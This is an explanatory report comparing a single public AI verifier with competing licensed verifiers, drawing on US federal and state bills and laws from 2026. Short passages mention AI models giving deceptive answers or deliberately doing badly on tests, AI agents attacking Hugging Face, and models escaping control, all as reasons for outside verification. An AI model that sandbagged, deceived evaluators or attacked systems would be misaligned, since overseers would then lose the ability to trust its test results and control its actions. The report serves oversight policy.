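# Should AI verification be done by a single government-backed body or by competing licensed verifiers?

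## What an AI verifier does, and the choices inside the question

An AI verifier is an outside party that checks whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, meets a stated safety standard or keeps its stated commitments. Accountants, test laboratories, rating agencies and government inspectors do comparable work in other industries, mostly under rules that took decades to settle. AI has few such rules so far. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies will work with an "independent external auditor", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

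Some lawmakers want more than voluntary promises from AI developers. The FRONTIER Act in Congress and California's SB 813 both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or their developers. Supporters of outside verification disagree about who should do it. Some favour a single verifier, a public or government-backed body whose verdict every covered developer must obtain. Others favour a licensed market, in which several private verifiers hold a state licence and compete for developers' business. Both approaches apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own threshold.

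### What there is to verify

A verifier can examine a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. It can examine the safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a user from getting that help. It can also examine the developer's practices, such as how the company protects the model's files from theft and who can halt a release.

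A narrower task is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out which capabilities it considers too dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether the company does what it promised in its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are enough to control the risk. A developer can fully follow a weak framework and pass a compliance review while its model remains dangerous.

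Outsiders can settle rather little of this from what developers publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give four reasons why, and expect the problem to grow:

- Developers may use their most dangerous systems only in-house, or offer them only to selected customers, so tests of the public product miss them.
- Developers withhold some details, such as their analysis of how an attacker might make a chemical or biological weapon, because publication would help the attacker.
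- Systems in which several models work together are becoming harder to understand from their final output.
- A capable model may produce deceptive answers, or deliberately do badly on a test.

The last of these is a problem for insiders too, although someone who can see a model's internal workings is more likely to notice it. Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. In the documents released alongside a model, developers often left out how the tests worked and sometimes who ran them. A reader of a published result usually could not tell whether the company had softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

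More disclosure would fix part of this, but some information is secret for good reason. The verifier's distinctive job is to examine that private evidence and give the public a conclusion. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. The public still has to trust the verifier instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the verifier is competent and has reasons to be honest.

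### One verification from start to finish

Suppose a developer has trained a new model. In its framework, the developer promises not to release a model that can give real help with a biological weapon unless safeguards reliably block that help. Checking this promise requires a standard, a choice of verifier, access, tests, a verdict, a consequence and, later, a re-check.

The standard has to define "real help" and "reliably" in terms a tester can measure. Homewood and colleagues describe three approaches. The verifier can apply the framework's wording as it stands, translate it into a list of controls and check that each one exists, or translate it into processes and rate how mature each is. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, advises evaluators to set the range of acceptable results before the test, since a threshold set afterwards can be chosen to fit the result. In this example, the standard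 is that skilled testers get dangerous help in no more than one attempt in a hundred.

Next, somebody chooses the verifier. Homewood and colleagues list candidates including the Big Four accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, consultancies, security auditors and law firms, alone or in combination. Few of them know both how to attack a model and how to audit a company, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai also complains that the White House accord doesn't settle who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and so has a commercial interest in formal entry requirements.

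The verifier then needs access to the company's internal reports, staff and technical systems. These show more of what the company does than its organisation charts and published policies, which show how it intends to govern itself. Access also creates a security risk, because sensitive material can leak through anyone who sees it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties. Other things equal, ten verifiers with deep access to frontier models are therefore harder to secure than one.

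Testing covers two kinds of work that Buck thinks people wrongly treat as one. The first is generating facts, for instance by having biologists try to extract dangerous instructions from a model. The second is analysing evidence, much of which the company itself has produced. The two require different skills, and Buck doubts that the same organisation should do both. Brundage and colleagues include both in what they call an audit. If Buck is right, the best number of verifiers may be different for generating facts than for making the final judgment.

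Neither kind of work is mature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. OpenAI has stressed that results also depend on the tools, memory and budget that testers give the model, according to a summary of its guidance in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom is the nonprofit that leads the campaign for a licensed market. Some outside testing serves purposes other than verification. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers also bring in outsiders to design specialised tests or to add capacity in busy periods.

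The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false pass approves a system that does not meet the standard; a false fail rejects one that does. In the example, suppose the testers make 100 attempts and pass the model if at most one succeeds. If the safeguards really let through two attempts in a hundred, the model should fail, but it will pass about 40% of the time by luck alone. If they let through only one in two hundred, the model should pass, but it will fail about 9% of the time. A stricter rule, under which a single success means failure, cuts the chance of a false pass to 13% and raises the chance of a false fail to 39%. Making 1,000 attempts and allowing ten successes brings both to about 1%. So strictness trades one error against the other, while better testing reduces both. (The arithmetic treats attempts as independent, which real attackers, who learn from each failure, are not.)

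The two errors also hurt different people. A false fail deprives the developer of sales and its customers of a useful product, and the developer knows about it at once. A false pass puts the public at risk, and may stay hidden until someone causes harm with the model.

A verifier can report more than a pass or fail. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which tell readers how much the verifier took on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best that current practice achieves, the verifier relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, it could rule out serious deception by the company, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Readers also need to know what the verifier left out because, as Desai notes, customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

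What happens after a failed assessment is a separate decision. Homewood and colleagues consider three options for a company acting voluntarily. It could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Fathom finds that proposals for government's role differ widely. Anthropic would let government block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, whereas OpenAI would give government only an advisory role.

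Finally, developers often change their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Homewood and colleagues suggest annual checks for their more ambitious options, but these would miss many of the changes unless events could trigger extra reviews.

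### One or many, public or private

How many verifiers there are and who owns them are separate choices, and other industries have examples of every combination. Public argument tends to pair "single" with "government" and "competing" with "private", but the proposals are more varied. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists audits of particular uses, an ecosystem of independent verification organizations (IVOs), a single independent or semi-independent testing entity, a government body that approves systems before release, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

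| | One body | Several bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | A drug regulator, whose approval a new medicine needs before sale | US bank supervisors: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state agencies |
| **Private** | A contractor with the exclusive right to carry out an official inspection, for instance of every car in a region | Financial auditors, from among which a company chooses |

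Verification can also be done by a single private company or by several public bodies. A contractor with exclusive rights to inspect cars works for profit, but the owner of a failed car cannot take it to a rival, and the contractor has to worry about whether the government will renew its contract. US bank supervisors are public, but a bank can change its main supervisor by changing its charter. Public ownership therefore does not by itself prevent verdict shopping, which means choosing, or threatening to choose, the verifier most likely to give a favourable result. The drug regulator is also less of a monopoly than it looks, because manufacturers sponsor the clinical trials and the regulator mainly judges the evidence.

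Separating the choice of ownership from the choice of number also makes the arguments easier to understand. Brundage and colleagues favour having private organisations do most of the auditing, with public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and to keep up with the industry. That argument concerns ownership, and a single private body with a government mandate could address it. They add that private auditing avoids concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. This argument is at least partly about number, because a private monopoly would also concentrate power, while several public bodies would spread it to some extent.

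Having "many" verifiers can mean two things. In financial auditing, each company normally has one auditor at a time, and auditors compete for the appointment. The open letter in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, instead calls for several evaluators inside each company at once, covering different risks and free to report where they disagree. That arrangement provides a second opinion, whereas in a market where each developer picks one verifier, only the developer can get a second opinion, and only before it signs the contract.

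### Choices that the slogans hide

Two schemes with the same number and ownership of verifiers can still behave quite differently, depending on a handful of further choices.

One choice is who writes the standard. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be three separate entities, with government setting the safety outcomes. According to Fathom, OpenAI would have CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, set only the audit method. That leaves open how safe a system must be. If verifiers decide this themselves, they can compete by lowering the standard as well as by testing less carefully.

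For now, the developer selects the verifier, if there is one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies picked. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically still choose their verifiers under the main IVO schemes. A regulator could instead assign verifiers without reducing their number.

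One choice is who pays the verifier. If developers pay, the fee comes from the company under review. Even a nonprofit can depend on that company for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The credits were used to run a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This shows how expensive a serious inquiry can be and who is best placed to cover the cost, though it does not show that METR's findings were lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would rule out any payment that depends on the findings. Developers could also pay without choosing their verifiers, by contributing to a common fund that somebody else uses to hire them.

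Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a poor verifier's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US listed companies. A single public verifier also needs oversight, most likely from courts and the legislature, but a government can't easily strike off its only verifier.

One choice is whether verification is compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes every strict verifier can stay out, and those that take part bear costs that the others avoid. Fathom, the leading advocate of a licensed market, would make verification mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, and voluntary for harms to individuals and property. In June 2026 it listed the choice between a single IVO and a competitive marketplace among the questions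 that are "genuinely open". It still wants a growing number of IVOs in both tiers, but it conceded that a marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one, where frontier models largely belong.

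## What the AI laws and bills of 2026 set up

In 2026, Illinois required large AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. California created an official status for verifiers but did not require any developer to use one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the biggest developers to hire a licensed IVO. The bill describes a licensed market in detail but still leaves much undecided.

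In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported the same month that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

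### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers, and by what standard

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has also, with its affiliates, taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether it follows that framework.
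- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain an IVO.

Probably only a handful of companies would need an IVO. They would undergo both of the reviews that Homewood and colleagues distinguish. A yearly audit would check compliance with the framework, and the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. The compliance auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. The June draft gave both jobs to IVOs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

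The IVO assesses catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

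This standard leaves a lot of room for judgment. Suppose a model brings $2 billion of benefits a year, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. An IVO that puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand expects an average loss of $100 million a year and approves the model. An IVO that puts the chance at one in twenty expects an average loss of $5 billion a year and rejects it. Nobody has good data on how often unprecedented events happen, so both IVOs could be honest. A developer could therefore get a favourable verdict by choosing an optimistic verifier, without any corruption.

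Federal rules could reduce this discretion. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments. But each IVO would still propose its own benchmarks and methods, so Congress, the Under Secretary and the verifiers would each shape part of the standard.

### Getting a licence, and losing it

An organisation applies for a licence by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the benchmarks and methods the organisation would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them. The plan also lists the organisation's subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people who would do the work.

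The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend safeguards but cannot install them. In practice, the Under Secretary would have to decide how good a plan must be, with advice from expert panels on particular risks.

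An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists if it stays responsible for the whole. A small laboratory that knows how to test for biological risks could take part without its own licence, but would have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This would help with the shortage Desai describes of organisations that can both attack a model and audit a company. A market with three licensed IVOs might also have many more organisations doing the testing.

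The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of several grounds:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading, or the IVO departs from it in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other obligations, such as reporting on time.
- Models that it verified fail to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation.

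The last ground makes an IVO's licence depend on its results as well as its procedures. The IVO can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure occurred because the developer did not make that correction. This ground covers false passes, but no ground on the list deals specifically with false fails.

But it may be hard to apply. A model can fall short of the standard for years without causing a catastrophe. To revoke an IVO's licence before anyone is hurt, the Under Secretary would need staff who can tell that the IVO's favourable verdict was wrong. A licensed market under this bill therefore still depends on a competent public body.

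### From the contract to an emergency order

Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. Since the licensing rules may take 180 days, the first contracts could come a year and a half or more after the bill became law. One such IVO is enough to start that year, and the bill sets no minimum or maximum number of licences, so the market could open with one seller.

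The IVO gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Its work also covers models the developer uses only in-house. The developer may impose security rules, but the report must describe any material limits on what the IVO could examine.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot keep an unfavourable one from the government. However, the text does not stop the developer from arguing with the IVO about a report while the IVO is drafting it. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion and publishes a redacted copy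 of the report. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report.

The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments at any time to reproduce a finding, check whether the developer made its corrections, or follow up an incident or a major change to the model. The order could go to the developer or to "a licensed IVO", and the text does not require this to be the one the developer chose. The government could therefore have one verifier repeat another's work, if there were more than one.

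Under the bill, private verifiers, possibly several, would assess models, but an unfavourable report would not by itself stop a model. Developers face fines of up to $1 million a day if they refuse access or fail to respond to a report, but the bill leaves the question of when corrections become compulsory to later rules. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, through a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of 90 days, which the Secretary can renew after a fresh finding.

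Nobody could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, so long as it held a licence at the time. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries resulting from the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Even then, an IVO that followed the Act and official guidance would have a complete defence. The bill also forbids IVOs to misstate their findings, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. The main legal discipline on a careless IVO would therefore be the threat of losing its licence.

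### Fees, rotation and assignment

The sponsors evidently want several IVOs. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on anything that hinders a "competitive and robust IVO market". The reports would cover how many IVOs are licensed, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are from the AI industry, and what barriers to entry exist.

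But the text leaves open several questions that determine how such a market would behave. It requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which implies that the developer chooses, and it gives the government no way to assign one for the regular assessments. A developer could keep the same IVO indefinitely or switch after every report. No rule requires an IVO that loses a client to explain why, or requires the new IVO to talk to the previous one.

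The bill also does not specify who pays the IVO, though it regulates payment for the yearly compliance audit. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs has no equivalent rules, even though their judgments matter more. If developers do pay, an IVO could get most of its income from a few AI companies while holding a licence that requires independence from the AI industry.

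The Under Secretary could fill some of these gaps. The bill requires the office to write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs disclose their funding sources, and those rules could ban fees that depend on the verdict. It is less clear whether they could require developers to change IVOs periodically or let the government assign them. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill, because a developer could challenge the Under Secretary's authority to make such a rule.

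### California approves verifiers without requiring verification

California's SB 813, by contrast, lost its strongest parts before it became law. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill, as written in 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this presumption, which would have rewarded developers for getting their models certified.

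By July 2026 the bill, which Fathom sponsored, would instead have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one to identify systems that substantially exceeded it. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both sets of standards. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 in January and accepted the final one by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

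The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose their own benchmarks and methods. A company may pay the IVO that assesses it "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant is free from the assessed company's control. No developer has to hire an IVO, and a favourable assessment is not a state endorsement.

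California will therefore decide who is qualified to verify AI, but not how safe an AI system must be. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, will help identify existing standards, but the law does not specify which one an IVO must apply. Two IVOs could reach different verdicts because they measured different things, and a customer who saw only that a state-designated IVO had approved a product might not notice the difference.

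Before the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and cybersecurity, the Assembly committee reported. TechNet, a technology trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting requirements in different states. The amendments removed the commission, which met much of the Chamber's objection, but they made another problem worse. The day after the main amendments, the Business Software Alliance complained in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the bill now gave legal significance to "identified standards" without saying who identifies them.

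That complaint concerns a clause that remained in the final law, which makes an audit performed to an identified standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The Alliance feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defence, and wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish fault. The final text does not include that statement. Companies may well feel this pressure, but in a voluntary scheme it is also one of the few things that could bring IVOs clients.

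The Alliance also objected that an IVO needs no minimum experience, no recognised accreditation and no independent validation of its methods. This is a fair criticism of the statute, although the agency can still add such requirements. The Alliance's broader argument is weaker. It says a designation scheme is premature because AI auditing is immature. Trade associations had earlier opposed AB 1405, a companion bill, partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked rules for auditors' conduct. A lack of qualified auditors may be a reason not to require audits, but it is hard to see why the state should also delay deciding what makes an auditor qualified.

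AB 1405 became law on the same day as SB 813. It requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits in California. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while taking part in its audit, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. The final law dropped an earlier version's ban on auditors joining a company for 12 months after auditing it.

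### Illinois, Virginia and Connecticut

Illinois requires annual third-party audits of large AI developers, a step California avoided. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) noted. The law applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly committee's description of the bill as the legislature passed it, they must hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law, including its duty to publish and follow a safety framework. The auditor gets access to the necessary materials, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary, and state officials can see the report.

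This is a compliance audit, much like the one the FRONTIER Act requires of large developers. It relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" to keep auditors careful, which is a weak safeguard in a field with few accepted standards. It also does not examine whether the developer's framework is adequate.

The Illinois law might not last long if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the Illinois law as one of the Act's targets. California's IVO designation would probably be safer, since SB 813 imposes no obligations on developers.

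As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have had a state agency license IVOs, according to *SB384* (2026), a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The enacted version, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, only orders a legislative commission to study whether an IVO framework is feasible, what it would cost and whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist. If the commission favours a framework, it must also consider licensing. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, but it is unclear whether the commission delivered it on time. Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot programme, which TechNet cited along with an Ohio IVO bill as evidence that states are taking different approaches.

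### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic wants compulsory verification. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, a single public agency, but qualified third parties would test the models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

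The framework that Anthropic released with the essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer publishes the redacted report. Controlling the redactions gives the developer more opportunity to hide an awkward finding, although the bill limits what the developer may remove and lets officials ask for a review.

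The FRONTIER Act leaves open how IVOs are paid. Anthropic suggests that the government fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. A pool would make an evaluator's next fee depend less on its verdict, but a developer that still chose its own evaluator could reward leniency by choosing the same one again. Anthropic suggests only that governments explore licensing, so under its proposal evaluators could start work without any public body's approval.

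According to Fathom's summary, OpenAI's proposal would limit the government to setting the audit method and giving advice. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. OpenAI is also a member of the Business Software Alliance, which opposed California's scheme even though it was voluntary. OpenAI may not have shared all of the group's objections.

### The measures side by side

None of these schemes creates a single verifier or sets how many there should be. In each scheme below, the company under review chooses its own verifier.

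| Scheme and status | Compulsory? | Who sets the standard | Who selects | Who pays | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (bill, in committee in September 2026) | Yes, for very large developers | Congress and the Under Secretary; IVOs propose methods | Developer | Not specified | Under Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (same bill) | Yes, for large and very large developers | Developer's framework, within federal minimum requirements | Developer | Developer may pay, but not by result | No licence to revoke |
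| California SB 813 (law; criteria due by January 2028) | No | No state safety standard; IVOs propose methods | Developer or other client | Client may pay, but not by result | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (law; register due by January 2029) | Registration is compulsory for auditors; the law does not itself require audits | The state law that the audit concerns | Client | Not specified in the official digest | Government Operations Agency |
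| Illinois SB 315 (law since July 2026) | Yes, every year, for large developers | State law and the developer's own framework | Developer | Developer, by implication | No licence described |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Yes | Government would publish standards for evaluators | Developer | Government or pooled funding suggested | Depends on whether government adopts licensing |

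## How competition between verifiers is supposed to raise standards

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want IVOs to compete, but competition can make verifiers more lenient as well as more skilful. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a detailed plan for getting the skill without the leniency. They proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), when Clark worked at OpenAI, and apply it to frontier models in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Anthropic would be a customer in such a market and so has a stake in the design, but Hadfield and Clark are candid about the plan's weak points.

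### Regulatory markets step by step

The plan has four steps:

1. The government fixes an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It does not prescribe how to achieve it.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them. Hadfield and Clark call them private regulators, because they could write technical requirements for their clients and, with the government's permission, fine them.
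3. The law requires every company in the field to buy the services of one licensed regulator. The company chooses which one, and may switch.
4. The government measures the results and suspends, restricts or revokes the licences of regulators whose clients fall short.

Clark and Hadfield use commercial drones as their example. Image-recognition software can misread a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In one well-known case, a model recognised a panda but identified a slightly altered copy of the picture as a gibbon, with near certainty. Someone might use this kind of adversarial attack against a delivery drone. An aviation agency or a city would therefore limit how often such attacks may succeed, and drone companies would have to hire a licensed regulator.

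The regulator might help its clients train their software on altered images, or test the software against attacks the clients have never seen. Such training is expensive and can make a drone perform worse. A regulator that found a method that was cheaper or reduced performance less would win clients, as long as it still met the government's limit. The government would check this by staging its own attacks. It could also cap each regulator's market share, and require a regulator that loses a client to hand over its test sets and results so that switching stays easy.

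In this plan, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Clark and Hadfield say they should not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the licence sets the required level. Competition can still improve safety indirectly, if better methods allow the government to demand more or if the government rewards regulators that do better than required, for instance with temporary exclusive access to part of the market.

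### What the plan takes for granted

The government has to be able to measure the outcome. An agency can count successful attacks on drones, but counting biological attacks would mean waiting for them to happen. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts license red-teaming companies, which try to make a model misbehave. A company would qualify if its work "warrants high confidence" that terrorists could not use the model to get better at producing certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more.

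That is a sensible way to start, but the experts would mostly be judging methods rather than measuring outcomes. They would need much of the knowledge required to test the models themselves, and the companies could use new methods only if the experts approved them. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would need technical staff and steady funding, but they expect it to need less than under direct regulation, because officials might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. For frontier AI this saving mostly disappears, since the FRONTIER Act would probably require only a handful of developers to hire an IVO.

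The small number of developers also weakens the threat to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies cannot sustain a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and must fear losing some. If five developers share two verifiers, revoking one verifier's licence leaves the other with a monopoly. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from credit rating, where financial rules relied so heavily on approved agencies that the threat to remove one was hard to believe.

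Finally, verifiers have to compete on method and cost rather than on leniency. A verifier can offer a quick, cheap assessment either by finding a better method or by skipping difficult tests, and the developer may be equally happy with both. This assumption therefore depends on the other two, because someone has to measure the results to tell such verifiers apart, and the difference matters only if there is a credible penalty. Hadfield and Clark hope that verifiers would expose rivals who cheat. Verifiers would know what careful work costs, but they would need to see some of a rival's confidential work to prove anything.

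Licensing several bodies may also produce little competition. In England and Wales, a public board created under a 2007 law oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, nine of them when Clark and Hadfield wrote. They consider this system very close to their own plan, but found that the regulators had barely changed their methods. Each regulator mostly serves one profession, such as barristers or solicitors, and a lawyer would have to retrain to switch regulators. AI developers could switch verifiers more easily, though a new verifier would need time to learn their systems.

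### Why several verifiers might do better than one

The argument for competition is stronger in AI than in most kinds of inspection because many of the necessary tests do not exist yet. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition software. Three check whether the training data represent different groups of people, three run statistical tests on the software's results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether it treats groups fairly. A single verifier might use only one of these approaches, and if that approach were flawed, every company's approval would depend on it.

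Suppose each of three methods has a 30% chance of producing a dependable test within a year. Three independent attempts have a 66% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% for a verifier that tries only one method. But someone must then recognise the good test and get the other verifiers to use it. A firm that sells tests has a reason to keep its best ones secret, and a developer may prefer a verifier that lacks them. The government could instead pay several research groups to develop tests and have a single verifier use the best. The argument therefore supports competition in inventing tests more strongly than in issuing verdicts, two tasks that Buck would separate anyway.

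Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would develop the tests well. They argue that even if agencies could hire the engineers, the public sector would not give those engineers the incentives and support to take risks on new technology. A market could attract investors, and staff could leave AI companies to start verification firms. In their 2020 paper, they imagined OpenAI's safety team becoming such a firm.

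Guaranteed customers could also make the field grow. Clark and Hadfield describe a programme in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a medical device manufacturer. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, by which time 14 organisations were doing audits. This growth is impressive, but it does not show that the audits were accurate. The auditors also had an established quality standard to apply, which AI verifiers lack. In the short run, five AI verifiers would probably divide up much the same experts that one would employ.

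Competition also avoids the concentration of power that worries Brundage and colleagues, since no captured or politicised verifier could decide for every developer. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the auditors in a thriving market. But a developer that chooses its own verifier needs to collude with only one. The protection would be greater if several verifiers examined each developer, or if developers could not predict which verifier they would get. A single licensing agency would still have power over all the verifiers.

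### What a monopoly certifier keeps to itself

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, gives another reason to worry about a monopoly. In a range of markets, a certifier with no competitor earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard, while competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn about quality.

Suppose sellers offer products whose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each seller knows what its product is worth, but buyers do not. A certifier can learn a product's value at no cost, and it announces in advance what it will charge and what it will publish.

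Suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays, so buyers can't use it to tell better products from worse ones. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, and pay the average value, $50, for a product with one. Every seller would then pay up to $50 for a certificate, so the certifier can charge almost that much.

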